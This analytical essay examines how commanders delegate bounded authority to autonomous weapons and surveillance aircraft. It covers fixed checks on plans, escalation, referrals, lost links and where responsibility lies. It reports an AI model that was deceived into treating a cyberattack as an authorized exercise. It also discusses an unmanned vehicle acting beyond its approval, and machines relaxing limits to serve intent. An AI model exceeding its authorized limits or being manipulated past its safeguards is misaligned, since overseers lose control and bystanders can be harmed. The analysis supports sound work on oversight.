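Value judgement then assesses and ranks M of these plans, where M is at most N. Two plans fail the crew's criterion, so M is 3, and the flight north of the ridge ranks first because it never loses track of the truck.

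In the final check, the behaviour generator compares the top plan with the node's authorized power and rejects it because the route crosses the border. The second plan, the descent to 3,200 metres, passes. The node gives the autopilot a new height and the camera a new pointing task, and records the revised plan where other nodes on its level can read it. If all three plans had failed the check, the node would have carried out a fail-safe action and informed the crew.

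The order of these steps separates how good a plan is from whether the node may carry it out. The node chooses the plan p with the highest value V(p) from those in P, the set of permitted actions. A formula like Omand's puts everything on one scale, so a large enough advantage can outweigh any harm, but here no value of V(p) can bring a forbidden plan into P. Because the node ranks plans before the final check, the crew can also see from the record that the border meant losing three minutes of video, and can decide whether to seek permission to cross.

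### When a machine takes over a person's node

Because people and programs occupy the same kind of node, engineers can replace one with the other without changing the rest of the hierarchy. Gillespie describes earlier work that applied this to a pilot who receives automated target identifications before releasing a weapon. The designers replaced human nodes step by step, and kept the system's pace slow enough for people to assess each action and for tactics and rules of engagement to change with it. The main problems were maintaining the link to the weapon and reliably distinguishing targets from civilian objects.

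In the rocket-launcher case, the image analyst would be an obvious candidate for automation. The analyst reports to the crew, labels vehicles, asks for a second look and warns of anything odd, but has no authority to declare a vehicle hostile. A program can take over this role, with the same superior and the same pictures. In Gillespie's account, liability then moves from the human leader to the organization that designed or maintains the automated node.

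The program replaces the analyst less fully than the diagram suggests. An organization's procedures limit what an analyst may do, but they don't list everything an analyst might notice. A good analyst who sees a child's bicycle leaning against the truck will mention it without having been told to report bicycles. The program will report it only if somebody listed such signs or trained it to flag them. So the engineers who replace the analyst with a program have to write down much that the unit previously left to common sense, and they may discover what they missed only after a mistake.

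### Why learning software stays out of the final check

Gillespie would allow machine learning, software that develops its behaviour from data, in every part of a node except the behaviour generator. Learning software can interpret images, predict when a road will be busy or propose a plan, which must pass the same final check as the other options. He is more wary of using it to rank options, because judging what matters is often subjective. He suggests that the next level up may need to confirm the ranking.

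He excludes learning from the behaviour generator because a learning system will always produce some answer, reasonable or not, and a fixed check must be able to reject it. If the check could learn, its limits could change. For example, a border rule might adjust itself after fifty harmless crossings and no longer enforce the border.

As an exception, he allows designers to use AI to develop a tool for comparing plans with limits, provided that they test it thoroughly and make sure that it cannot change after installation. He correctly calls the behaviour of such a tool deterministic. A fixed neural network always gives the same answer to the same picture, but nobody can infer from this what answer it will give to a picture that testers never showed it.

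The check is also only as reliable as the information it receives. Suppose a node may follow only trucks that carry launch rails. If learned software in its sensory processing labels a lorry full of pipes as a launcher, the behaviour generator will find "launcher" on the list of permitted targets and allow the pursuit. Limits that mention launchers, civilians or hostile acts are subject to all the errors of the software that recognizes them. Limits on position, height and time are much safer because they rely on instruments, though an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation.

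### What a commander can settle before take-off

In Gillespie's scheme, the next level up can temporarily change a node's limits, and the human leader can restrict its authorized power if its behaviour begins to look untrustworthy. If the next level up is also a machine, a sensible rule would be that no node can grant an authority it does not hold, because otherwise a program without the authority to fire could give it to another.

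Air defence units already use a very compact limit, the weapons control status. In US and NATO doctrine it has three settings:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

The settings differ most in what they allow the battery to do about an unknown aircraft. The battery leaves it alone under "tight" but may shoot it down under "free". A commander can change the setting with one word over a poor radio link, and a machine could apply the change immediately.

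The system doesn't work as well for attacks on the ground. "Free" relies on there being few civilians in the sky, whereas under Additional Protocol I attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. "Tight" requires targets to be "positively identified", which raises the problem of the farmer's lorry again. "Hold" has an exception for self-defence that was written for crews whose lives were at risk, so a commander who doesn't want an uncrewed aircraft to shoot back at a gun on a rooftop has to say so.

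The status also leaves out where and for how long it applies. An aircraft that searches at 150 kilometres an hour with a camera covering a strip 2 kilometres wide sees 300 square kilometres in an hour and 2,400 in eight. A time limit of eight hours alone would let it pass over many villages that nobody had studied. If the commander confines it to a valley of 240 square kilometres, it covers the whole valley in 48 minutes and then starts again. The area limit keeps the aircraft over people and buildings that the planners have studied, and the time limit stops it from relying on outdated information.

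### A language for giving orders

Commanders also have to tell the machine what they want. Christopher Miller of the American firm Smart Information Flow Technologies compares this with delegation among people. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five ways to instruct a subordinate, each with its own duty:

- Give a goal, such as "find the launcher". The subordinate must achieve it by any means available or report that it cannot.
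- Give a plan, such as "search the valley from south to north". The subordinate must follow it whatever the result, or report that it cannot.
- Name something to avoid, such as flying over the town. The subordinate must avoid it if possible and otherwise report.
- Name something to include, such as a pass over the bridge at noon. The subordinate must do it if possible and otherwise report.
- Give a policy, such as "prefer a long look to a quick search". The subordinate must make the best choices it can under those priorities.

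In Miller's account, delegating opens a "window of control authority" for the subordinate. The supervisor can make the window wide or narrow and require the subordinate to check in before taking particular steps or using particular resources.

Miller's team built a prototype for unmanned combat aircraft, modelled on a sports team's playbook. The operator picks a play such as "airfield denial", which the software stores as a flight in, an attack and a flight out, with an optional attack on air defences. The operator must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software fills in the rest or reports that it can't, for instance because the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to reach the target. An operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify each stage in detail.

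Giving a command in five selections saves a lot of effort, but it leaves nearly every other choice to the software. A goal alone sets no limits, because it allows "any means available" rather than a closed list of actions. The limits have to come from instructions about what to avoid, which the prototype did not yet accept, though Miller thought they would be easy to add. Even with those instructions, his subordinate avoids a forbidden valley "if possible" and reports if it cannot, whereas a node with authorized power may not enter the valley at all. Either rule may work for a route, but the stricter one is plainly better for the release of a weapon.

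### Orders that an officer and a robot can both read

The Naval Postgraduate School, a university for American officers, has worked on machine-readable orders since the 1990s. In early work with an underwater vehicle called Phoenix, its researchers used a general form of logical reasoning to do the job of a submarine commander. This worked at sea, but the team later realized that nobody could, in general, prove such a mission correct beforehand. Phoenix's successor, Aries, moved among a finite number of defined states, so the researchers could check every possible outcome before launch.

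In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) extended this method to missions that may involve force. The weapons manufacturer Raytheon funded the project. They divide a mission into phases, such as launch, search, track and return. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, such as an actual or impending breach of an ethical constraint, and the mission order specifies which phase follows each result. An eight-phase mission has only 24 possible phase results, so a reviewer can check them all.

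Some rules of engagement enter the order as conditions for the success or failure of a phase. Others become authority given in advance, time-outs, safe zones or periods during which a permission holds. Software then translates the order into logical statements and checks it for contradictions and missing steps. The planners also run it in a simulator. A commanding officer must be able to read and approve the order, and if the officer can't follow it, Brutzman and colleagues take this as a sign that it is badly defined.

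Four simulated naval missions tested the method, ranging from rescuing a sailor overboard to a case of deception. In the hardest one, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off the electronic signals of a warship. Under a simple order to sense, decide and act, the unmanned systems respond by attacking the hospital ship, which would be a war crime. A second order adds a step to identify the source of the signals and requires a person to authorize lethal force. Nobody authorizes it, so the systems raise an alert and look for the real attacker.

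The scenario shows how much depends on the wording of an order, but it is weak evidence of how well the second order would work at sea, because the researchers invented the trick and knew the answer. Most of the protection also comes from human approval, and a tired officer might have mistaken the decoy for a warship too. The logical check has a narrower use. It finds orders that permit and forbid the same thing or lead to a phase nobody has defined, but it could pass an order to attack in the wrong valley, since that order may contain no contradiction.

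### A sample set of limits

A commander might write the following order for an aircraft sent to search the valley for the rocket launcher and, with approval, strike it. The figures are invented, and a real order would be longer.

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop rocket fire on the town. All authority to strike ends if the crew reports that this purpose has lapsed. |
| Area | A box 20 by 12 kilometres over the valley, and nowhere within 3 kilometres of the border. |
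| Height | 3,000 to 6,000 metres. |
| Time | 06:00 to 14:00. The search ends at 14:00 even if fuel remains. |
| Fuel | Land with at least 30 kilograms. |
| Actions the aircraft may take alone | Choose its route and height, point the camera, follow a vehicle inside the box, mark a vehicle for the crew. |
| Actions that need approval | Aim a laser at a vehicle, send its position to another armed unit, release a weapon. |
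| Weapons control status | Hold from take-off, with no firing in self-defence. The approving officer may change it to tight for one identified vehicle. Never free. |
| Each approval to strike | One small missile at one vehicle. It lapses after 10 minutes, or sooner if the vehicle moves more than 50 metres or a bystander comes within 60 metres. |
| Protected places | No release within 200 metres of any place on the no-strike list. |
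| Lost link | Weapons return to hold. |
| Changes | Any crew member may tighten a limit. Only the mission commander may loosen one, and the log records who did so and when. |

The aircraft can check most of these lines with a clock, a fuel gauge and a map. Two depend on recognition, one to identify the vehicle and the other to notice the bystander. The line about purpose depends entirely on people.

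The order can still fail, even though it looks careful. Suppose the officer approves a strike at 11:00. At 11:06 the truck rolls forward 45 metres and stops beside a barn where a family has been sheltering since before the aircraft arrived. The truck has moved less than 50 metres, the approval has four minutes left, the barn is not on the no-strike list and the camera shows nobody nearby. Every check passes, so the limits would allow the attack, though an attentive crew might still stop it.

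Any distance the commander sets will be wrong in some cases. If the commander reduced the 50 metres to 10, a truck that edged forward into its firing position would cancel the approval, and the rockets might be in the air before the officer could renew it.

Gillespie accepts that his scheme places the burden of safety on whoever specifies what a node must pass upwards, but he argues that this is manageable when the specification covers one function in one node with a defined authority. His argument is persuasive for a firm limit such as a fuel reserve, but much less so for the 50-metre figure, which stands in for a judgement about what a moving truck might endanger. Whoever set that figure made part of the decision to attack, perhaps days earlier and without having seen the barn.

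### How orders age

The valley order became dangerous in six minutes. On a longer flight, more of the conditions the order's author assumed will have changed. Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, looked to medicine because patients face a similar problem when they write an advance care directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

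Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an advance control directive, which would authorize beforehand what an autonomous system may do while people cannot usefully intervene. Events might move too fast for them, as in missile defence, or too slowly for anyone to stay alert, as on a long undersea patrol.

Most of the work would come before the document. The commander would go through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down the fast situations and speed up the slow ones until a person could follow each choice. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive:

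- a general description of the machine, including its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions that it needs
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal and governance framework
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- the division of responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander
- safety procedures
- arrangements for recovering a damaged machine
- the records it must keep

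The order for the valley has some obvious gaps when compared with this list. It doesn't mention fog or make clear where the manufacturer's responsibility ends.

Devitt also expects planning to cover cases where the machine should not act. She imagines an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard. Helping may reveal the vessel's position. If its closed list of permitted actions does not include helping, it must sail past by default. The commander would then be responsible for that outcome too, and should have considered it beforehand.

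In medicine, a patient's directive carries more weight when the patient understood the choices and discussed them with doctors more than once. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. If the staff give a commander only part of the relevant information, signing the directive is not a free decision, and the commander does not meet one of the conditions for moral responsibility. A signed directive is therefore weak evidence that the commander knowingly granted the authority in it.

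Devitt acknowledges that medical researchers have found much evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and even a long conversation cannot cover every combination of diagnosis and treatment. War is similarly unpredictable. Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

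The first half of her answer is sound and argues for short lists of simple tasks. The second half both supports and weakens her argument. She recalls that British forces came close to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War while following a detailed, phased plan. Soldiers can abandon a failing plan, but a machine that cannot depart from its directive will keep following it after the reasons for it have gone.

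Commanders can limit this ageing by attaching conditions to an order as well as an expiry time. The approval in the valley lapses if the truck moves, and the whole order could lapse if fog forms or refugees enter the valley. Each added condition protects people only if a person or system detects that it has been met, and it also sends more decisions back to the crew.

### Whether intent can override a limit

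Another remedy is to give the machine the reason for the order and let it adapt. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, borrowing Devitt's phrase but giving it a different meaning. The approach is modelled on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how.

They contrast it with "meaningful human control", a common demand in debates on autonomous weapons, which they take to mean direct oversight by a person who can intervene. Like Edwards, they have doubts about such oversight when an enemy jams the link or events move too fast for the operator. In their version, a commander states an intent and sets limits, and the machine acts on its own initiative within them.

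In a fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks a partly hidden route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2% to 3% and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends the commander a request, but it doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander receives the news and approves when the vehicle is partway along the detour.

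Under Gillespie's definition, the vehicle acted without authority, although most people would want it to take the detour. A soldier's life is at stake, and if the journey takes an hour, the detour exceeds the limit by little more than a minute. Because the commander later approved the detour, nobody will blame the vehicle's operators, but it was unauthorized when the vehicle took it. Hepworth and colleagues regard the episode as disciplined initiative, although they also want machines to stay within certified bounds, and the story doesn't fully reconcile the two.

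The same reasoning would be alarming in the valley, where the intent is to stop rockets falling on the town. If the link dropped while the truck was raising its launcher, an aircraft that could relax its limits to serve this intent might fire without approval. It would be most likely to override a limit when the stakes were high and it could not reach anyone, which is when the commander most needs the limit to hold.

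The commander can avoid much of the disagreement by writing the exception beforehand. The order to the ground vehicle could have included the line "If I do not answer within two minutes, you may take a detour of up to 10%." The vehicle would then have had the authority to take the detour. This works best for limits that protect the mission, such as a limit on delay. When a limit protects bystanders, the commander would have good reason to write no exception and to let the machine use the commander's intent only to narrow what it does.

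The two approaches also differ in how an inquiry would assign responsibility. Under Gillespie's approach, investigators would look for one person or role-holder. Hepworth and colleagues keep ultimate authority with the commander, but look for accountability in the military unit as a whole, through its training, procedures and doctrine. After a strike on the barn, investigators following Gillespie would look for whoever chose the 50 metres, while those following Hepworth and colleagues might find fault in many places and hold no one in particular responsible.

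### Authority that nobody knowingly gave

A machine in service may exercise more authority than its commander meant to grant, even if every order was clear. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies how institutions govern autonomous systems, described several ways this happens. The simplest is delay. If a machine is set to act unless someone stops it, it can finish before anyone is able to intervene.

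An enemy may also deceive a machine into exceeding its limits. Oktenli cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers tricked a model into treating the operation as an authorized defensive exercise, and it then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organizations. The model's own safeguards failed because they relied on information the attackers could manipulate.

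Oktenli therefore wants a separate mechanism, outside the AI system and preferably anchored in hardware, to decide whether each action is authorized. Before any serious step, the machine would have to pause for a fixed period and abandon the action if no authorization arrived. It would have less freedom to act alone as the possible harm grew, so it might move its camera unaided but would need a person's approval to strike near civilians. Gillespie's behaviour generator rests on a similar idea, but it is part of the node. Oktenli's mechanism would treat the AI system as a black box, which suits units that receive software they did not build and cannot inspect.

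*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), from the manufacturer BAE Systems, describes a fixed, non-learning layer that checks every proposed action against geofences, safety policies, human authorization and rules of engagement. It illustrates this with a story in which a team of drones finds a target, plans the strike and then stops because a person must make the next decision. The paper offers no test results. A fixed layer can check a geofence, but rules of engagement that depend on terms such as "hostile intent" are much harder to check.

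The most awkward problem Oktenli raises is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the aircraft over the valley may aim its laser at any lorry with a launch rail, and a second aircraft, under another commander, may fire at whatever a friendly laser marks. The first aircraft marks the lorry full of pipes, and the second destroys it. Both aircraft have stayed within their authority, but no one has decided to attack the lorry.

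The limits on all the nodes together restrict what the whole system can do, as Gillespie argues, but it may still be able to carry out attacks that no commander would have approved. In 4D/RCS, a superior node manages interactions between the nodes beneath it. It could detect the combination if both aircraft had the same superior and its world model covered them both, but these two aircraft have different superiors. Oktenli's own remedies might stop the missile at the last moment, but he doesn't explain how a check would detect from the earlier steps that an attack was taking shape.

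For now, the people who write the orders have to provide the protection. The order for the valley requires approval before the aircraft aims its laser or passes a position to another armed unit. Neither action hurts anyone by itself, so a writer who considered only that aircraft would have had little reason to restrict them. To see the need for approval, someone had to read the second aircraft's orders as well.

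## What happens when the machine cannot decide

Strict limits will sometimes leave a machine with no permitted action. If every plan fails the node's final check, the aircraft is still in the air and the truck may still be moving. Someone must decide in advance what the aircraft will do next and whom it will notify.

### Four reasons a node gets stuck

The remedy depends on the reason. In the valley, a node might face any of these:

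- No permitted option. The truck drives north, and every route that would keep it in view enters the forbidden strip along the border. The node needs someone to widen its limits or change its task.
- Too much uncertainty. The order requires 90% confidence before the aircraft marks a vehicle as a launcher, and the recognition software reports 60%. The node needs a better picture, perhaps from another angle.
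- Conflict with another node. Two aircraft plan to use the same band of height over the same ridge at 11:00. Each plan is within its own node's authority, so someone has to decide which task matters more.
- A reserved decision. The identification is good and the missile is ready, but only the approving officer may order its release. Nothing has gone wrong, and the node needs that officer's decision.

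A message that reads only "unable to proceed" can lead the commander to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose the software is 60% confident and the commander, who wants the search to move on, lowers the required confidence to 50%. The aircraft can now mark the truck, but the truck is just as likely as before to be carrying pipes. The commander may be entitled to accept that risk, but should know that lowering the requirement means accepting it.

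*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* describes a hierarchy in which nodes on the same level compare their revised plans and try to resolve any conflict between them. If they fail, the node above them can change the timing of one task or move resources between the two. If the aircraft are under different commanders, the conflict has to go up to the lowest headquarters that commands both, which may be several levels up.

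### From the next option to someone with authority

When a plan fails the check, Gillespie's design follows a fixed sequence:

1. The node drops the rejected plan and tries the next one in its ranking.
2. If no plan passes, the node carries out its fail-safe action and informs its superior.
3. The superior reconsiders its own options. It may change the task, give it to another node or temporarily loosen the subordinate's limits.
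4. If the superior has no acceptable option either, it passes the problem up, and so on until the problem reaches a person with the authority to settle it.

The aircraft takes the fail-safe action before it gets an answer, so it doesn't continue unsafely while it waits. At the border strip, for instance, the mission manager keeps the aircraft circling at the line with its camera pointed up the road, and alerts the crew. The crew cannot let it cross, because only the mission commander may loosen a limit. But they can ask whether another aircraft farther east has the road in view, which the mission manager could not do. Higher levels bring new options as well as more authority, so it makes sense for each one to work on the problem before passing it on. Gillespie also regards escalation as a guard against small errors building up into an unreasonable action that no person has assessed.

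Each level of command that handles a request adds delay. If three levels need 40 seconds each, the answer takes two minutes, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres. Planners can shorten the path by naming in the order who makes each kind of decision, so that a request to fire goes straight to the approving officer while the levels in between receive a copy. This departs from the rule that each node has one superior, so the order must state whose decision stands if the crew and the officer disagree.

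The first step needs care when the rejected action is reserved for a person. If an aircraft may not release its own missile, its next-ranked plan might be to aim a laser to guide someone else's. The valley order blocks that plan by requiring approval for the laser too. In general, when an attack is reserved for a person, every means of bringing it about should be reserved as well.

When the right person is busy, Gillespie suggests setting up a temporary substitute chain of command, or delaying the lower task and letting automatic functions manage the consequences. He also considers a robotic planetary explorer that takes instructions from Earth and, at times, from visiting astronauts. He assumes its designers would stop anyone on Earth from sending instructions while an astronaut was in charge. An aircraft that one crew launches and another flies on its mission needs a similar rule, because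 a referral sent during the handover could otherwise get two answers or none.

### What a referral must carry

Gillespie says the control station should present each unresolved problem clearly, with the relevant information and the options the system considered. Some control stations may learn their user's habits and adapt what they display, but they must still show whatever the person needs in order to accept responsibility for the outcome.

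Suppose the truck in the valley rolls forward 70 metres at 11:06 and stops 15 metres from the barn. The approval to strike lapses because the truck has moved more than 50 metres. The aircraft could then send a referral like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Do you approve one small missile against vehicle 3 in its new position? |
| Options considered | Strike now; keep watching; wait for the vehicle to leave the barn. Rejected: attack from the north, which crosses the border strip. |
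| Predicted consequences | Strike now: vehicle destroyed; the barn is inside the missile's 25-metre radius. Keep watching: the vehicle may fire. |
| Confidence | Launch rail: 92%. People in the barn: no estimate. The camera has had the barn in view only since 10:20. |
| Time left | Answer needed by 11:10:00, the earliest time at which the vehicle could fire. |
| Without an answer | The weapon stays on hold and the aircraft keeps watching. |

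The question must require a decision. An officer who acknowledges a report such as "Vehicle 3 has moved" has not approved anything. The message includes the rejected option and the reason for rejecting it so that the officer can see that a limit ruled it out and that a commander could change that limit. The two confidence entries are separate because a single score for the whole situation would hide the fact that nobody knows who is in the barn, and the decision may depend on that.

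The deadline is given as a clock time because "three minutes" would be wrong by the time the officer read it. The message may take twenty seconds to cross a satellite link and then wait another minute behind other messages.

Gillespie also wants the system to label outside information with its source and an estimate of its reliability, since a court may later decide that the information was clearly unsuitable. Anything a person adds should stay separate from the sensor data. If an analyst enters that a family is sheltering in a barn, the log should show who supplied this information and when.

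Even a complete referral can list only the options the machine formed. The officer's best option might be to radio a patrol that can see the barn door, but the aircraft may not know the patrol exists. For such cases, Gillespie's design lets the person examine the underlying data and add information that widens the range of options.

### When responsibility passes

Responsibility for a referred decision could pass to the officer when the aircraft sends the message, when the message arrives or when the officer accepts it. If it passed when the message was sent, a designer could shift the blame to an officer whose radio was off. Arrival is easier to defend and software can log it, but a message can arrive while the officer is dealing with another aircraft.

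The best choice is for the person to confirm that they accept control from the machine. Pilots who share a cockpit already do this. One says "you have control" and the other confirms it, so that neither wrongly assumes the other is flying.

Until an officer accepts a referral from the aircraft, the people who set the aircraft's limits and fail-safe action should remain responsible for what it does. The officer on duty also has to attend to referrals, since otherwise an officer could avoid responsibility by never accepting one. After accepting, the officer is responsible for the judgement, but it should be assessed only on the information in the referral. If the aircraft sent false information, the people who built or approved the faulty part are still responsible for that.

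Civil aviation law has not settled how to hand a flight over between a pilot and a machine. In *Aviation Autonomy*, the Law Commission of England and Wales (2026) recommended keeping the current legal rule that a flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Anyone who can change the aircraft's course counts as a remote pilot, even if they only watch. If no one can, the commission thinks the pilot's responsibilities should broadly shift to the operator, the person or company that runs the flight.

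The commission noted that the industry and its regulators had hardly discussed aircraft that switch between the two in flight, and thought there was too little information to recommend a general change in the law to permit switching. If the government does permit it, the commission wants the rules to state the conditions for a transfer and who is legally responsible before, during and after it. A military order should do the same for referrals. The transfer itself is the hardest period to cover, because each side may reasonably believe that the other has the decision.

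### Answered in time, answered late, link lost

Suppose the officer accepts the referral about the barn at 11:07:30 and approves the strike at 11:09. The aircraft confirms that the truck has not moved and no bystander is in view, then fires. The officer is accountable for judging that stopping the rockets was worth the danger to anyone in the barn. If the launch rail turns out to be a ladder, an enquiry would also question whoever built the recognition software and whoever approved it for use. If a child had run into view before the aircraft fired, the enquiry would look at the people responsible for the final check.

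Suppose the approval arrives at 11:10:20. The aircraft should reject it, because the officer was judging a situation that may no longer exist. It should still obey a late refusal and stop whatever it can. If the truck fires at 11:10:05 and people in the town die, the officer has to explain the delay. An officer who had time to decide but didn't is at fault. If the officer was handling referrals from six aircraft at once, the commander who assigned that workload bears more of the responsibility.

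An order could treat an officer's silence as consent, with a line such as "fire at 11:10 unless told otherwise". If the officer said nothing, the machine would fire without the officer's approval, and the decision to fire would belong to whoever wrote that line.

When the link fails, neither end can confirm what the other has received. If the aircraft refers a decision and receives no reply, it cannot detect whether nobody answered or the answer was lost. An officer who sends an approval does not know whether it arrived. The aircraft can acknowledge the approval, but then it cannot detect whether the acknowledgement arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both ends certain that they agree.

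Time limits help because the officer and the aircraft both have clocks. If the officer sends an approval at 11:09 that expires after ten minutes, the officer knows at 11:19 that it has expired, even without hearing from the aircraft. Until then, anyone planning to send troops to the truck has to allow for a missile strike on it.

The valley order also returns weapons to hold when the link drops, but the aircraft must first detect the loss. If the crew's station sends a signal every second and the aircraft treats ten missed signals as a lost link, it could still act on an earlier approval during those ten seconds.

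When an aircraft loses its link, the people at the control station cannot answer for a choice they had no chance to make. Responsibility for what it does then lies with the people who chose its lost-link action and the commander who sent it where jamming was likely. They could hardly call the failure unforeseeable. The first American policy on autonomous weapons, from 2012, listed degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

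An order can also grant authority that exists only while the link is down. The Law Commission proposes something similar for remotely piloted passenger aircraft. Cabin crew could take over the pilot's powers to restrain a passenger, but only when communicating with the pilot was impracticable. In the valley, the commander might allow the aircraft to leave its search area to avoid a storm if it cannot reach the crew. Authorising it to fire when the link is down would be far more dangerous, because an enemy could jam the link.

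### The fail-safe action as an earlier decision

Holding fire or flying home can look like doing nothing. In fact someone chose that action before the flight, usually with less information than a person watching the screen would have had. It can also cause harm:

| What happens | Fail-safe action | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails while the aircraft is watching over a patrol | Circle, then fly home | The patrol walks into an ambush that the camera would have shown |
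| The truck drives into the border strip | Stop at the line | The truck fires from beyond it |
| An approval lapses as the launcher is rising | Hold fire | Rockets hit the town |
| The link fails while a laser-guided missile is in flight | Move the laser to empty ground chosen beforehand | Someone has since walked onto that ground |
| The engine fails with no runway in reach | Come down in a chosen field | People are working in the field |

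In each case the machine makes only a control-system decision, but the person who wrote its rule may have had to make a command judgement, such as whether to risk the patrol or risk losing the aircraft.

For attacks on the ground, planners have a good legal reason to make an aircraft hold fire when it cannot decide. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but the rules on targeting do not oblige them to attack. An aircraft that holds fire can also often attack later. The case for holding fire is much weaker for a gun that defends a ship from incoming missiles, because the missiles may kill the crew within seconds and there may be no civilians nearby. Planners therefore need to choose fail-safe actions for each mission, and often for each phase of it.

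Whoever decides how the aircraft responds to a lost link also needs to consider how an enemy could exploit that response. If the aircraft always flies home, a rocket crew can drive it away from their launch site by jamming the link. An aircraft that stays and keeps recording would be harder to drive away, but it would burn fuel and might be shot down.

### The American rule to stop or ask

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, contains a short version of the escalation sequence. Under paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b), autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons should complete an attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If they cannot, they must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

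The 2012 edition mentioned only time, and required systems to "seek" input from a "human operator". The new edition's "obtain" is stricter, because a system that asks for input and continues without a reply has sought input but not obtained it. The new edition also omits "human" here, but that matters less. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the edition also dropped the word from its definition of an autonomous weapon, but defined an operator as a person.

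*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control by an operator from control through design and testing, and places the 2012 clause under direct control. This is only partly right, because a system that ends an attack by itself is following its designers' instructions and may not involve an operator.

The clause leaves designers and commanders to decide when a system should stop and when it should ask, what the question should contain, and how long to wait for an answer. It also isn't quite a rule for each attack, since the directive says that testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that systems will behave in this way.

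The directive also excludes unarmed aircraft, so the clause doesn't cover a surveillance drone that marks a truck for somebody else to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would presumably bring it under the clause.

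The wording may already have changed. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) described the clause as current policy in March 2026. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS reported. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so anyone relying on the clause should check for a later edition.

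### The responsibility gap

Even when a machine's action can be traced to a designer or planner, it may not be fair to hold them responsible for it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. If a machine keeps learning in use, he argued, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be blamed. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

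The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for the machine's decision. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and they do not control what it decides after learning from experience. The commander's orders do not determine its choices either. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can make it suffer. He held that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

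Both arguments apply most strongly to a machine with a lot of freedom, and armed forces can restrict that freedom. Gillespie keeps learning out of the final check, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the American directive requires a system to be retested if machine learning changes how it operates. These restrictions address much of Matthias's concern about machines that change in use, but even a fixed program can surprise its testers.

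In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the legal scholar Tim McFarland treats an autonomous weapon as a tool whose behaviour people have determined in advance, and he rejects the idea that a decision passes to the machine. As the operator controls less of that behaviour, the people who develop and deploy the weapon control more of it, and responsibility should move to them.

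This account of where control goes is convincing, but criminal law may have trouble holding developers responsible. In *Mind the Gap* (2014), McFarland and Tim McCormack had examined whether developers could be liable for war crimes. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and developers may finish their work years before one begins. Prosecutors would also have to prove what each developer knew and intended, in a project that may have employed hundreds of people.

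Another reply relies on command responsibility. Under this doctrine, military commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit machines directly, because a machine cannot commit a crime. But commanders also answer for their own decisions, including the decision to deploy a weapon, and what they knew at the time matters a great deal.

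When a machine refers uncertain cases to a commander, the messages record what the commander knew about its limitations. A commander who has received thirty messages about farm lorries that look like launchers, and who sends the aircraft out unchanged the next morning, can hardly claim that an attack on a lorry was unforeseeable. This weakens Sparrow's argument as it applies to machines that refer uncertain cases. It helps less with a machine that misidentifies a target with high confidence, because that machine sends no message.

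Gillespie's answer is his traceability rule, which requires a person or role-holder behind every action. To make this possible, he wants designers to separate human nodes clearly from automated ones and to record who or what authorized each action. The rule gives an enquiry somebody to question. Whether that person deserves blame depends on whether they had the authority, information and time to act differently. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An organization could meet the traceability rule by naming such a person for every decision.

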